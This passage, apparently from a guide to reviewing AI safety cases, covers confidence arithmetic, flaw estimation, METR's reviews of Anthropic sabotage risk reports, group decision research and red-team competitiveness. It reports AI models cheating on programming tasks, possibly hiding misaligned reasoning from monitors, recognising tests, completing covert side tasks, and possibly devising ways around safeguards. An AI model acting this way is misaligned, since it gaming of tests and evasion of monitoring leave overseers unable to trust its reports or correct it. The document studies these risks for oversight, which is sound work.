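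Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by their confidence that the lines are independent. If that confidence is 90%, this reduces 99.5% to about 90%, less than the 95% from testing alone. That can't be right, because a second line that merely repeats the first doesn't make the tests worse. If we instead assume a 90% chance that the lines are independent, and use 95% for the case where they aren't, the result is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

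A different problem with averages is that an author can raise them without adding evidence. Graydon and Holloway, who examined 12 methods of calculating confidence, point out that two parts at 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%. If the author splits the stronger part into ten, each still at 95%, the average rises to 91%. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived, since someone who divides one test campaign into ten should be less confident in each piece. An author who wants a high figure may not make that adjustment, so the organiser should report the weakest part alongside the average.

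### Are the numbers too subjective to use?

All these calculations start from somebody's opinion, and critics such as Graydon and Holloway worry that the results look more precise than they are. *Defeater Cards* adds that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour. With the product method, every stated warrant lowers the result, so an author who leaves warrants out gets a higher figure. Assurance 2.0 allows manual adjustments to correct for this, but Barrett and colleagues admit that the adjustments are ad hoc.

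Avoiding numbers can also be dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. As an example of the opposite danger, they cite the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on numerical risk estimates even though engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather.

Barrett and colleagues reply to critics that producing the numbers can improve the safety case, even if the numbers are hard to trust. To put a figure on the shutdown, for example, experts have to ask how closely the test resembled an emergency, and may discover that nobody has tested it at a weekend. This is plausible, but the researchers worked on only one small part of a case and did not compare it with a case discussed without numbers. Asking experts for their reasons alone might have the same effect.

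Numbers are more clearly useful for comparisons, and Barrett and colleagues agree with Bloomfield and Rushby on this. If the company has already planned a drill, the effort needed to settle the doubt about pressure might fall from 0.8 to 0.4. That would double the doubt's score to 1.70, putting it above the score for detection. When a small change in the inputs reverses the order of two objections, the team should treat them as equally urgent.

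A board should not approve a model just because its confidence figure has passed a threshold. *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0* recommends such probabilities mainly for less critical systems and for assessing residual doubts, and a model that could kill thousands of people is a highly critical system.

### Estimating how many flaws are left

A ranking covers only the objections somebody has raised. Reviewers can use capture-recapture to estimate how many flaws they have missed. Bloomfield tried this method on the lists from two language models. Suppose Ana finds 12 flaws, Ben finds 10, and six are on both lists. Ben found half of the flaws Ana found. If he also found half of all the flaws, there would be 20 in total. Together they found 12 + 10 − 6, or 16, so four would remain.

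The organiser can also plant flaws to estimate how many real ones remain. If reviewers find seven of ten planted flaws and 14 real ones, and are equally good at finding both kinds, the 14 are 70% of the real flaws. That again implies 20 in total, with six still to find. The organiser should plant the flaws in a copy of the case and give the adjudicator a list of them, so that none ends up in the version the board reads.

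Small numbers make both estimates rough. If two of the six flaws that Ana and Ben seemed to share turn out to be different, the estimated total rises from 20 to 30 (12 × 10 / 4). Carelessly merging different flaws can therefore make a review look much more complete than it is.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture to decide whether to keep inspecting a document. According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014), the method was more accurate than fitting a curve to the inspection data, but it needs at least four inspectors to give suitable results. Ana and Ben are only two people, so their figures illustrate the principle but are too weak to base a decision on.

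Some versions allow for differences between flaws or between reviewers. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018), which applies the method to software testing by large groups of outsiders, cites a systematic review that found three such versions the most effective. One of them, Chao's estimator, estimates the number of unseen flaws as *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *f*₁ is the number of flaws that exactly one reviewer found and *f*₂ is the number that exactly two found. If four reviewers find eight flaws once each and four flaws twice each, the estimate is 64/8, or eight, unseen flaws.

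Good results in software don't guarantee good results for safety cases, because people may disagree about whether an objection to an argument identifies a real flaw. Reviewers should therefore count only objections the adjudicator has upheld.

Shared blind spots make both kinds of estimate too low. Suppose the case has 30 flaws, and ten of them depend on something no reviewer knows, such as how the recovery software works. Ana and Ben can find only the other 20. They may get the same counts as before, 12 and 10 with six in common, and estimate a total of 20. They would think four flaws remain when the true number is 14.

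Planted flaws don't solve this, because organisers plant only errors they can think of. The reviewers might find seven of the ten planted flaws and 14 of the 20 real ones within their reach, and the estimate would again be 20. A third reviewer with the same background would not find the ten real flaws beyond their reach either.

The estimate can also be too high. If Ana and Ben each concentrate on a different branch of the argument, their lists will share few flaws even if they find nearly everything between them. The organiser should therefore use the lists from the first reading, when everyone has read the whole case alone.

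### When to stop looking

Because of these blind spots, a low estimate is not enough reason to stop, although a high one is a good reason to continue. The organiser should write the stopping rule before the review begins, when nobody knows yet whether it will delay a release. A sensible rule would require a ruling on every objection, a low estimate from at least four independent readers, and a final round by people with different expertise who have not seen the case before. If that round produces an objection that would change the decision, the search continues.

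A final round without serious objections is limited evidence that none remain, just as 400 failed attacks on a model are limited evidence that no attack would succeed. Even if 14% of new objections were serious, a round of 20 would include no serious ones about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰).

The team can stop much earlier if an upheld objection defeats the main claim, since the developer will have to revise the case anyway. If the team runs out of time or money, the review ends but the safety case is still incomplete, and the report to the board should list the open objections and the claims they leave unsupported.

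### Accepting the doubts that remain

Some doubts will remain after any search. Bloomfield and Rushby sort them into four classes:

| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Significant | The risk from this one doubt is above the threshold for concern. |
| Minor | The risk from this one doubt is below the threshold, but many like it could exceed it together. |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts is small enough to stay below the threshold. |
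| Negligible | Even many doubts of this kind stay below the threshold together. |

Only negligible doubts and manageable groups of minor doubts can be left unresolved at the end. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking program might be acceptable, but not 100. Someone therefore has to count similar doubts and assess their combined risk.

Listing a doubt as "residual" does not mean anyone has accepted it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* asks reviewers to check that somebody has assessed the risk, communicated it and accepted it. For the doubt that the safety officer might hesitate to switch off a profitable model, the record could look like this (the details are invented):

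| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Doubt and affected claim | The officer might hesitate, so the shutdown could take longer than one day. |
| Why it remains | Drills can't reproduce the pressure of losing real revenue. |
| Likelihood | 15% in an emergency. Six experts gave estimates from 5% to 30%. |
| Worst harm | One more day of attacks, with up to $140 million of damage. |
| Similar doubts | Two others concern staff under pressure. The combined risk is below the board's limit. |
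| Acceptance | The board accepted the risk on a stated date, after reading the critic's objection. |
| Reopening | If daily revenue doubles or a drill takes more than 12 hours, and in any case after six months. |

The person or body that accepts the risk should have the power to stop the release and should not have written the safety case. The record should also include the reasons for the estimated likelihood and worst harm.

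The developer could not complete such a record for the doubt about detecting new types of attack, because nobody can credibly say what the worst harm would be. Even if the board signed it, the 7-day claim would remain unsupported.

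## What METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports found

The team that reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case had to work almost entirely from published documents. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, saw much more when it reviewed risk reports by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR published reviews of two reports on sabotage and of one section of a third report. All the reviews concerned models already in use. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion each time, but in its May review, it found the report's evidence too weak to establish that conclusion.

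METR sorts its objections by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about one of the claims but doesn't change the main conclusion, while a critical issue probably would. None of the published reviews lists a critical issue.

### October 2025: the pilot report on Claude Opus 4

In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was "very low, but not completely negligible", and that the same held for Opus 4.1. Anthropic wrote the report as practice; its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not yet require one for these models.

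Anthropic rested much of its argument on three general claims:

1. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

The first two claims are part of an inability argument, and the third is part of a trustworthiness argument. Anthropic then went through nine ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of later models.

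METR began its official review on 20 August 2025. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what METR received: the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review, sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests (which examine whether a model pursues goals its developer did not intend), and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 was below the next capability threshold. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

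In addition to using what Anthropic chose to send, METR wrote an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its assessment would depend on, and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. One assumption was that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on tests, and another was that training had not penalised the model for writing out reasoning about deception. A developer might never think to state such warrants, so a checklist of this kind is a good way for outsiders to find them.

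METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. By the time it finished, it had interviewed only one, whose beliefs did not differ substantially from those answers. The check is sensible, but one interview provides little evidence.

The checklist led to an important correction. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out and still act on them. People and programs that monitor the written reasoning would then miss those intentions.

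METR's main objection was that Anthropic's second claim covers complex tasks, but a model might find it simple to keep a bad goal out of its written reasoning or to recognise that it is being tested. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory do "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without writing any of it down. Anthropic had used the second claim to argue that its alignment tests were trustworthy, so the objection weakened the third claim too. Evidence about complex deception can't rule out simple deception, a problem that resembles the equivocation over "uplift" in the cyber misuse template.

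Another significant issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging its safety research or poisoning its training data. METR pointed out that current models might manage such sabotage if a company took no precautions.

Some of the smaller objections also concerned whether the evidence supported the claims. Anthropic had cited how easily users can trick Opus 4 into misbehaving as a sign that it could not carry out complicated plans. METR saw almost no connection between the two.

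Despite these objections, METR mostly agreed with the second and third claims and fully agreed that the overall risk was low, partly because of the model's limited abilities. An earlier draft of its review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of those 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 no longer appear.

### What the internal reviewers contributed

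Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the same report from inside the company. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the report, the team had access to all the same information and checked the facts. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) write in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that both sets of reviewers endorsed the assessed level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the two reviews, though not with every concern, and say the work led them to substantially revise their account of the threats and to change how Anthropic trains its models.

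Bowman and colleagues describe the two teams' doubts together, so their summary doesn't show what only the insiders or only the outsiders noticed. The outsiders' clearest contribution is the correction about training pressure. Anthropic's staff had the evidence in the company's records or could obtain it, but they investigated it properly only after METR asked.

An organiser also couldn't use the overlap between the two reviews to estimate how many flaws both teams had missed. METR received the draft internal review shortly after starting its own, so the two searches were not independent. Anthropic shared its internal reviews with METR again in 2026. Sharing them saves time, but outside reviewers should submit their own objections first.

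### March 2026: two versions of the report on Opus 4.6

Anthropic prepared its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 to comply with the Responsible Scaling Policy, so more depended on this report than on the pilot. Like the pilot, it concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR received a draft on 11 February 2026, including the five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public version, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR finished its review weeks after Opus 4.6 was released to the public, too late to influence the launch.

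METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) makes two main objections. The first is about Anthropic's alignment tests, which relied heavily on artificial scenarios, including some designed to tempt a misaligned model into misbehaving. METR expects that models can recognise such scenarios as artificial, so good behaviour in them is weak evidence unless the developer finds out how often the model notices and whether it then behaves differently.

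METR also knew of bad behaviour that made it doubt how much the tests would catch. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of its attempts. METR cautions that it did not check the two models in the same way, and cheating on a programming task is much less serious than planning a catastrophe. But if the tests can miss mild misbehaviour, they may also miss worse behaviour. METR therefore rated itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the tests.

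METR's second main objection was that the report contained little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Anthropic relied mostly on a small survey of its employees, which became the main subject of METR's next review.

Anthropic's answers to METR's questions sometimes helped its case. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but that people had checked these and found that they did not look more worrying than the rest. After learning more about the scan and its results, METR reduced its objection from significant to minor.

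Opus 4.6 had done well in SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. In another answer, Anthropic told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

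METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February, and Anthropic replied with a revised report six days later. The second edition of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the revised report. The number of significant issues fell from eight to six, and the number of minor ones from 15 to nine.

Most of the objections that disappeared were about unclear or incomplete reasoning. For instance, Anthropic had based one claim on the assumption that dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, although earlier stages of training could also produce them. Six days of rewriting couldn't resolve most of the significant issues that remained, because they required new experiments, such as training a model to reason without revealing its intentions and measuring how well it does so.

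Anthropic could probably have settled one of the remaining issues easily. Its 2025 conclusion had depended on no other major AI developer using a Claude model at scale, since another company might have weaker safeguards. The Opus 4.6 report omitted this condition, and METR asked for it in both editions. Anthropic could have added it in a sentence if it was still true; otherwise, the argument about sabotage at other developers needed more support.

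METR (2026) recommends reading the review of the first version, because it describes the report as METR originally received it. This is good practice for any review, because a reader who sees only the objections to a corrected report can't tell how many mistakes the developer had missed.

### May 2026: a survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 has a section on automated research. If an AI could do research entirely by itself, it might greatly speed up the development of dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI. Anthropic argued that a catastrophe of this kind from Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model was very unlikely. Its reasoning had roughly four steps:

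1. Opus 4.6 can't easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. It is therefore not close to fully automating AI research.
3. AI research serves as an early warning for other fields.
4. The risk from automated research in any field is therefore very low for now.

The first step rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to show the upper limit of its abilities. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the survey in detail. Anthropic had given METR the survey questions, summaries of later exchanges with participants, and some further evidence about the model.

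The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 40% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. Even if all 16 had chosen it, their average estimate could have been 40%, which is not very low.

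Anthropic's wording may also have steered the answers. It told employees at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the capability threshold in or out, and the heading above the crucial question mentioned abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered this a minor issue. It was more sceptical about whether employees can judge such things at all, because its own trials with software developers had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers about how AI affects people's work.

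The sample was also small. If, for illustration, one in ten employees had seen the model do a researcher's job, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶).

Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest answer at first. Three said a replacement was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR had no reason to believe the messages put strong pressure on them. But Anthropic contacted only people whose answers implied more risk, so it could find misunderstandings that overstated the model's capability but not ones that understated it. It should have asked either all 16 or none of them to explain their answers.

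METR also found a mistake in Anthropic's summary of the answers. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five never directly answered the question a second time. The summary should have said that 15 participants put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR had made a similar mistake in March, when it wrote that all five had changed their answers to no. It learned of the missing answer from Anthropic's account of the exchanges, which shows how much an outside review can depend on seeing the records behind a summary.

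METR also objected to the argument's second and fourth steps, because AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it. For example, models could write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the research direction. On the third step, METR thought AI research probably was an early warning for other fields, but it wanted Anthropic to argue for this.

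METR (2026) did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion", and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only the report's evidence to rely on. It still agreed with the conclusion because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do this kind of research, and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating an important field in months of public use.

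METR expected Anthropic to respond by stating that one participant had not answered directly and by adding the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. Assuming Anthropic would make these changes, METR removed one significant and one minor issue from an updated review. The changes would make the report more accurate, but they would not make the survey better evidence.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

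METR's position is consistent because it had evidence that wasn't in the report. It had already written in March that it was more confident partly because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without major incidents. A board deciding whether to release the model would not have had that evidence from public use, so with only the February report, it would have had good reason to refuse.

The lack of incidents is also much better evidence for the May conclusion than for the March one. If a model could do a researcher's job, many customers would try to use it for that, and people would soon hear about it. But a model that was good at hiding its goals could go months without causing a visible incident.

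METR's severity labels can obscure this difference between a true conclusion and a good argument. METR wrote that without outside evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have called some of the issues critical if the answers had been inadequate. The absence of critical issues therefore partly reflects what METR already believed about the model. METR's tables are more helpful because METR rates the reasoning in them separately from its agreement with each claim. In May, for example, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found significant issues with the reasoning. An organiser should ask reviewers for both verdicts, and a board should use the verdict on the reasoning to decide whether the developer has made its case.

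### Who chooses the reviewer and who approves publication

Anthropic chose METR to do the 2025 review as a pilot for a possible future system of accountability. In 2026 METR also led its own assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* (2026), which collects METR's announcements, the companies let METR test internal models, read their reasoning and examine non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one.

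| Exercise | Who wrote the risk assessment | Company's rights before publication |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 review | Anthropic | It checked METR's text under a non-disclosure agreement and changed nothing. |
| March 2026 reviews | Anthropic | It could redact text or veto publication. METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less. |
| May 2026 reviews | Anthropic | It could redact text or veto publication. It redacted nothing. |
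| Frontier Risk Report | METR | Companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control. |

The veto is the most worrying of these rights. If a developer can block bad reviews, the published ones will be more favorable on average than the full set. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared. It also let METR publish its very critical May review. METR still wants to limit such rights to redacting sensitive information, which would be a better rule because other developers may be less tolerant of criticism.

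METR also read the text Anthropic had redacted from its reports and reviewed the redactions. It considered how much text was missing, whether the stated reasons were correct, whether secrecy was worth the loss of transparency, and whether any of the hidden text mattered to METR's objections. It found the redactions in both sabotage reports justified on the whole, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage in the second.

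This check covers only text that a developer marks as redacted. The section on automated research had no marked redactions, yet in it Anthropic relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including the survey itself. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

Reviews can also stop if nobody has to request them. METR does not appear to have reviewed an Anthropic risk report since May 2026. thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. He thinks the Trust should at least request one next time.

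In September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside evaluators a different kind of access from what METR had in its Anthropic reviews. METR received documents and answers, often after asking for them, and in May it saw only summaries of the messages to the five employees. An embedded evaluator with an employee's access could read the messages themselves. OpenAI's November agreements fell short of that, according to thezvi. Even evaluators with full access might still need the company's approval to publish their findings, so they need a written agreement on publication before they start.

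## How the results depend on what the reviewers know

METR doubted Anthropic's survey partly because of its own trials with software developers. Reviewers without that experience might have accepted the 16 answers. A method for finding flaws can produce an objection only if a participant knows the relevant fact or can work it out.

Reviewers learn more about the system with some methods than with others. Analysts who use STPA have to find out how each command could fail, so they may discover the recovery software by interviewing engineers. In a pre-mortem, people mostly write down what they already know. If none of them has heard of the recovery software, nobody will mention it, even with a good facilitator. A language model may suggest that a shutdown might not last, but it has no information about what this developer's servers do unless someone gives it the documents.

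### What a clean result means

A review that finds nothing may mean that the safety case is sound or that the panel lacked the knowledge to judge it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the case has a serious flaw, which a well-informed panel would find 80% of the time and a badly informed panel 20% of the time. If the well-informed panel finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. If the badly informed panel finds nothing, it falls only to 0.4/0.9, or about 44%.

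The organiser can't look up a panel's detection rate but can test it in each subject by planting errors in the case, such as three in its logic, three about cyberattacks and three about the developer's servers. A panel that finds all the logical errors and none of the server errors is probably good at logic, but its failure to report problems with the shutdown is very weak evidence that there are none. An engineer who isn't on the panel should write the server errors, since the organiser may not know enough to write them. Seed questions can test the panel's knowledge in a similar way.

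It also helps to ask why reviewers raised no objection to a claim. They may have checked a record or worked through the reasoning, or each may have assumed that a colleague would know, in which case nobody has reviewed the claim.

### How much individual reviewers differ

According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the six reviewers' experience of AI, AI evaluations and safety assurance was "clearly correlated" with how readily they spotted problems at their first reading.

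This is plausible but weak evidence. The paper doesn't report how many concerns each person raised or how the team measured experience. Six people can easily produce such a pattern by chance. If three were experienced and three were not, the experienced ones would take the top three places by luck one time in 20, and looser patterns that also look like a correlation would be more common. One of the six helped invent the review method, so that person alone may account for much of the result. The paper also combines three kinds of experience, so an organiser can't tell which kind to look for.

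The first reading is better evidence for using several reviewers. The paper says many of the later findings were already evident at that point, "at least when aggregated across the observations of all the team", which suggests that no single reader saw everything. The less experienced members may have noticed things the others missed, though the paper doesn't say who raised what.

An organiser who can't recruit more experts can ask each reader to take a different point of view. One could read the case as a criminal planning a new attack, another as an engineer on the night shift, and a third as an executive concerned about revenue. This should make their lists of possible failures overlap less, but it doesn't give them the knowledge that a real engineer, for example, would have.

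The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case recommend that, after the first reading, the leader give each member work that suits their background. This often leaves only one person who knows a given subject, and the others depend on that person to speak up.

### What only one reviewer knows

Groups tend to discuss what all their members know and neglect what only one member knows. Psychologists call a task a hidden profile if members can identify the best choice only by combining facts they hold separately.

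In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose a student president from three invented candidates. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. Groups whose members had all the information chose A 83% of the time.

In another version, each student learned only two of A's good points but all four of the bad ones. For B, each student learned all four good points and just one bad one. The four students together still had every fact about A and B, so they could have worked out that A was better, but groups tended to choose the candidate who had the most support before the discussion. Members' memories afterwards showed that the discussion had preserved their distorted picture of the candidates.

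Stasser and Titus explain the problem with an example in which three people share seven arguments for one option and four for another. The same numbers could arise in a review of the 7-day claim (the details are invented):

| | Engineer | Incident responder | Governance expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons to accept the claim that everyone knows | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Doubts that everyone knows | 1 | 1 | 1 |
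| Doubts that only this person knows | The recovery software restarts the model. The status page is unreliable. | Attacks can stay hidden for weeks. Reports lie unread at weekends. | Executives dislike losing revenue. They can overrule the safety officer. |
| Total this person sees | 4 reasons, 3 doubts | 4 reasons, 3 doubts | 4 reasons, 3 doubts |

Each reviewer knows slightly more reasons to accept the claim than to doubt it, but together they know seven reasons to doubt it and only four to accept it.

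Discussion may not reveal this. Suppose each person has a 40% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact that all three know comes up 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), while a fact that only one person knows comes up 40% of the time. On average, the group hears 3.1 of the four reasons and 3.2 of the seven doubts, so the claim looks evenly balanced. In Stasser and Titus's model, people are also more likely to mention facts that support what they already prefer. Since all three initially lean towards acceptance, this would make the claim look even better.

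In a safety review, a single doubt can refute a claim, so getting reviewers to mention every doubt matters more than the balance. At 40%, the engineer would probably never bring up the recovery software.

### What helps groups to share what they know

Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that the quality of groups' decisions in that meta-analysis had a correlation of 0.56 with the share of unique facts they brought up, but only 0.25 with the share of discussion they spent on unique facts. Squaring these correlations shows that the two measures account for about 31% and 6% of the variation in decision quality.

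An organiser should therefore make sure that every fact known to only one reviewer comes up at least once, and worry less about how long people discuss it. The correlations don't prove that sharing facts improves decisions, since capable groups may do both. But Winquist and Larson (1998, *Information pooling*) found something similar when they asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about what everyone knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected their decisions.

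Groups can choose wrongly even when their members share every fact they know. Faulmüller and colleagues, cited by Nicholson and colleagues, estimated that almost half of all groups would do so, because people judge new facts by whether they fit what they already prefer. In *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012) therefore want groups to improve how they process information as well as how they discuss it.

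Nicholson and colleagues describe many attempts to help groups with hidden profiles:

| What researchers tried | Result |
|---|---|
| Changing the size of the group | No improvement in information exchange or decisions |
| Making the group answer to an outside audience | No improvement in either |
| Having each member argue for a different option | More unshared information, but no better decisions |
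| Including someone who disagrees with the majority | Improvement in both |
| Ranking all the options | Improvement in both |
| Telling members who knows about what | Improvement in both |
| Exchanging facts before preferences | 40% of groups found the best option, against 7% that started with preferences |

Adding reviewers, or telling them that the board will read their report, is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. Giving everyone a list of who knows about what, and asking for facts before opinions, would be better. In a related experiment, some participants received invented information about what the other group members preferred. Only 28% of them found the best option, compared with 61% of those who were told nothing about preferences. Participants did worse even when they were told that one of the others preferred the best option.

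This is a reason to adjust the IDEA protocol, in which experts see each other's estimates before they talk. The organiser could first circulate the facts behind the estimates and reveal the numbers later. The experiments tested how people choose between options, not how they estimate probabilities, so the change is a sensible precaution but unproven.

Nicholson and colleagues also tested an exercise much like a pre-mortem. After making a hiring decision, groups imagined that it had gone badly wrong, explained why, and could then change the decision. Across two studies, the exercise improved both information exchange and decisions. This supports pre-mortems more directly than the drop in confidence that Veinott and colleagues found in their flu study.

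Assigned critics can help too. In *Uncovering hidden profiles* (2013), Waddell, Roberto and Yoon found that groups using devil's advocacy made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely. The devil's advocacy groups also had more personal conflict. The researchers warn that the benefit may shrink when the best option is harder to discover.

Whether the reviewers know each other may also matter. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a crime to solve. When everyone had the same clues, groups of strangers did best, but when critical clues were not given to everyone, groups in which at least two people knew each other did best. An organiser who recruits strangers for their different knowledge should give them time to work together before the review begins.

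In all these experiments, the researchers knew which facts were important and had given each one to somebody. A review panel may not know which facts are important, and its members may not have all of them. Better discussion can bring out what an engineer knows about the recovery software, but only if the panel includes that engineer.

### Matching the attackers and the AI

Developers also rely on a red team's knowledge when they argue that a model can't cause a catastrophe. Red teamers list plans by which people or the model itself could cause one, then design safe test tasks that the model would have to manage for those plans to succeed. If the model fails the tasks, the developer concludes that it can't carry out the plans. This conclusion doesn't cover plans that the red team didn't think of. Clymer and colleagues therefore add the premise that the red team is "sufficiently competitive"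 with users and the AI systems at devising such plans.

Red teams will inevitably miss something. To show that its red team can compete with human attackers, a developer has to work out who might attack, what resources they have and how motivated they are. Attackers could also spend more time than the red team. In an illustrative case, ten red teamers who work 400 hours each put in 4,000 hours. If only one in 100,000 of a model's 100 million users spends ten hours trying to misuse it, attackers put in 10,000 hours.

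Attackers can also make a model more capable by building software around it, for example to give it tools or have it work in steps. A red team is unlikely to find the best software for every task. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers show a margin of safety by testing the model on easier versions of a dangerous task. If it fails even those, a modest improvement in the surrounding software probably won't make it dangerous. Developers can also watch for such improvements and withdraw the model if necessary, but this works only if nobody has stolen a copy.

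The AI itself is a harder opponent. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing how well it plans, because a poor planner is unlikely to think of an attack that the red team missed. As models get better at planning, the margin of safety shrinks until this argument no longer works. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) cite the stealth and situational awareness of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack, and say that inability arguments will likely stop being viable for the most capable models.

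Developers who switch to a control argument still need the same premise about plans for getting around their safeguards. The red team has some advantages, since it knows about secret safeguards, can try an attack repeatedly and can get help from AI. Clymer and colleagues think these advantages may be enough for moderately capable models. But a model whose work people can no longer check reliably might come up with ways around the safeguards that no red team would consider. They add that this isn't certain, since the model can't spend all its computing power on planning an escape.

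The people reviewing the safety case have the same limitation. They can check whether the red team had enough time, skill and access, but they can't list the plans everyone has missed. They should therefore ask for evidence that the red team is competitive, for example by asking whether it rediscovered attacks that the organiser knew about but had withheld. Even good results on such attacks would be little evidence that the red team could find plans that only a more capable AI could devise.

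### Testing what the decision-maker understands

Whoever decides whether to use a model also has to understand the safety case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a good safety case used to show that at least its authors understood the system. This is less certain now that developers are in a hurry and AI can write a convincing document. In August 2026, they proposed requiring decision-makers to show what they understand and state what they don't.

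The proposal divides the decision-maker's understanding into four parts: the argument for safety, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and why this is the right decision to be making. The decision-maker should be able to explain each part, trace the reasoning, predict the effects of changes, find weaknesses, and say how the case would have to be revised.

Nobody can understand everything in a large safety case, so decision-makers may rely on experts if they state where they do so and why they trust those experts. They also keep a register of what they don't understand, where the main things they record are whether they understand each point and whether their decision depends on understanding it. A board member may not need to know how an evaluation works if only its result matters. If the decision does depend on something the board member doesn't understand, they have to learn it,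 justify relying on somebody else, or not decide.

Four people spent 12 weeks trying this out, with support from a team leader and the method's developer. Their backgrounds were in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy. They played experts and decision-makers at RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wanted to use Gemini 2.5 to write product code.

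The team first looked at whether RobotCorp could reuse Google DeepMind's scheming case. RobotCorp could not rely on it, partly because the case depended on Google's own oversight and covered only "severe harm". Earlier reviewers had taken that to mean losses above $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. The team added safeguards and changed the question from whether to deploy the coding agent to whether to keep investing in the safeguards and evidence needed to deploy it.

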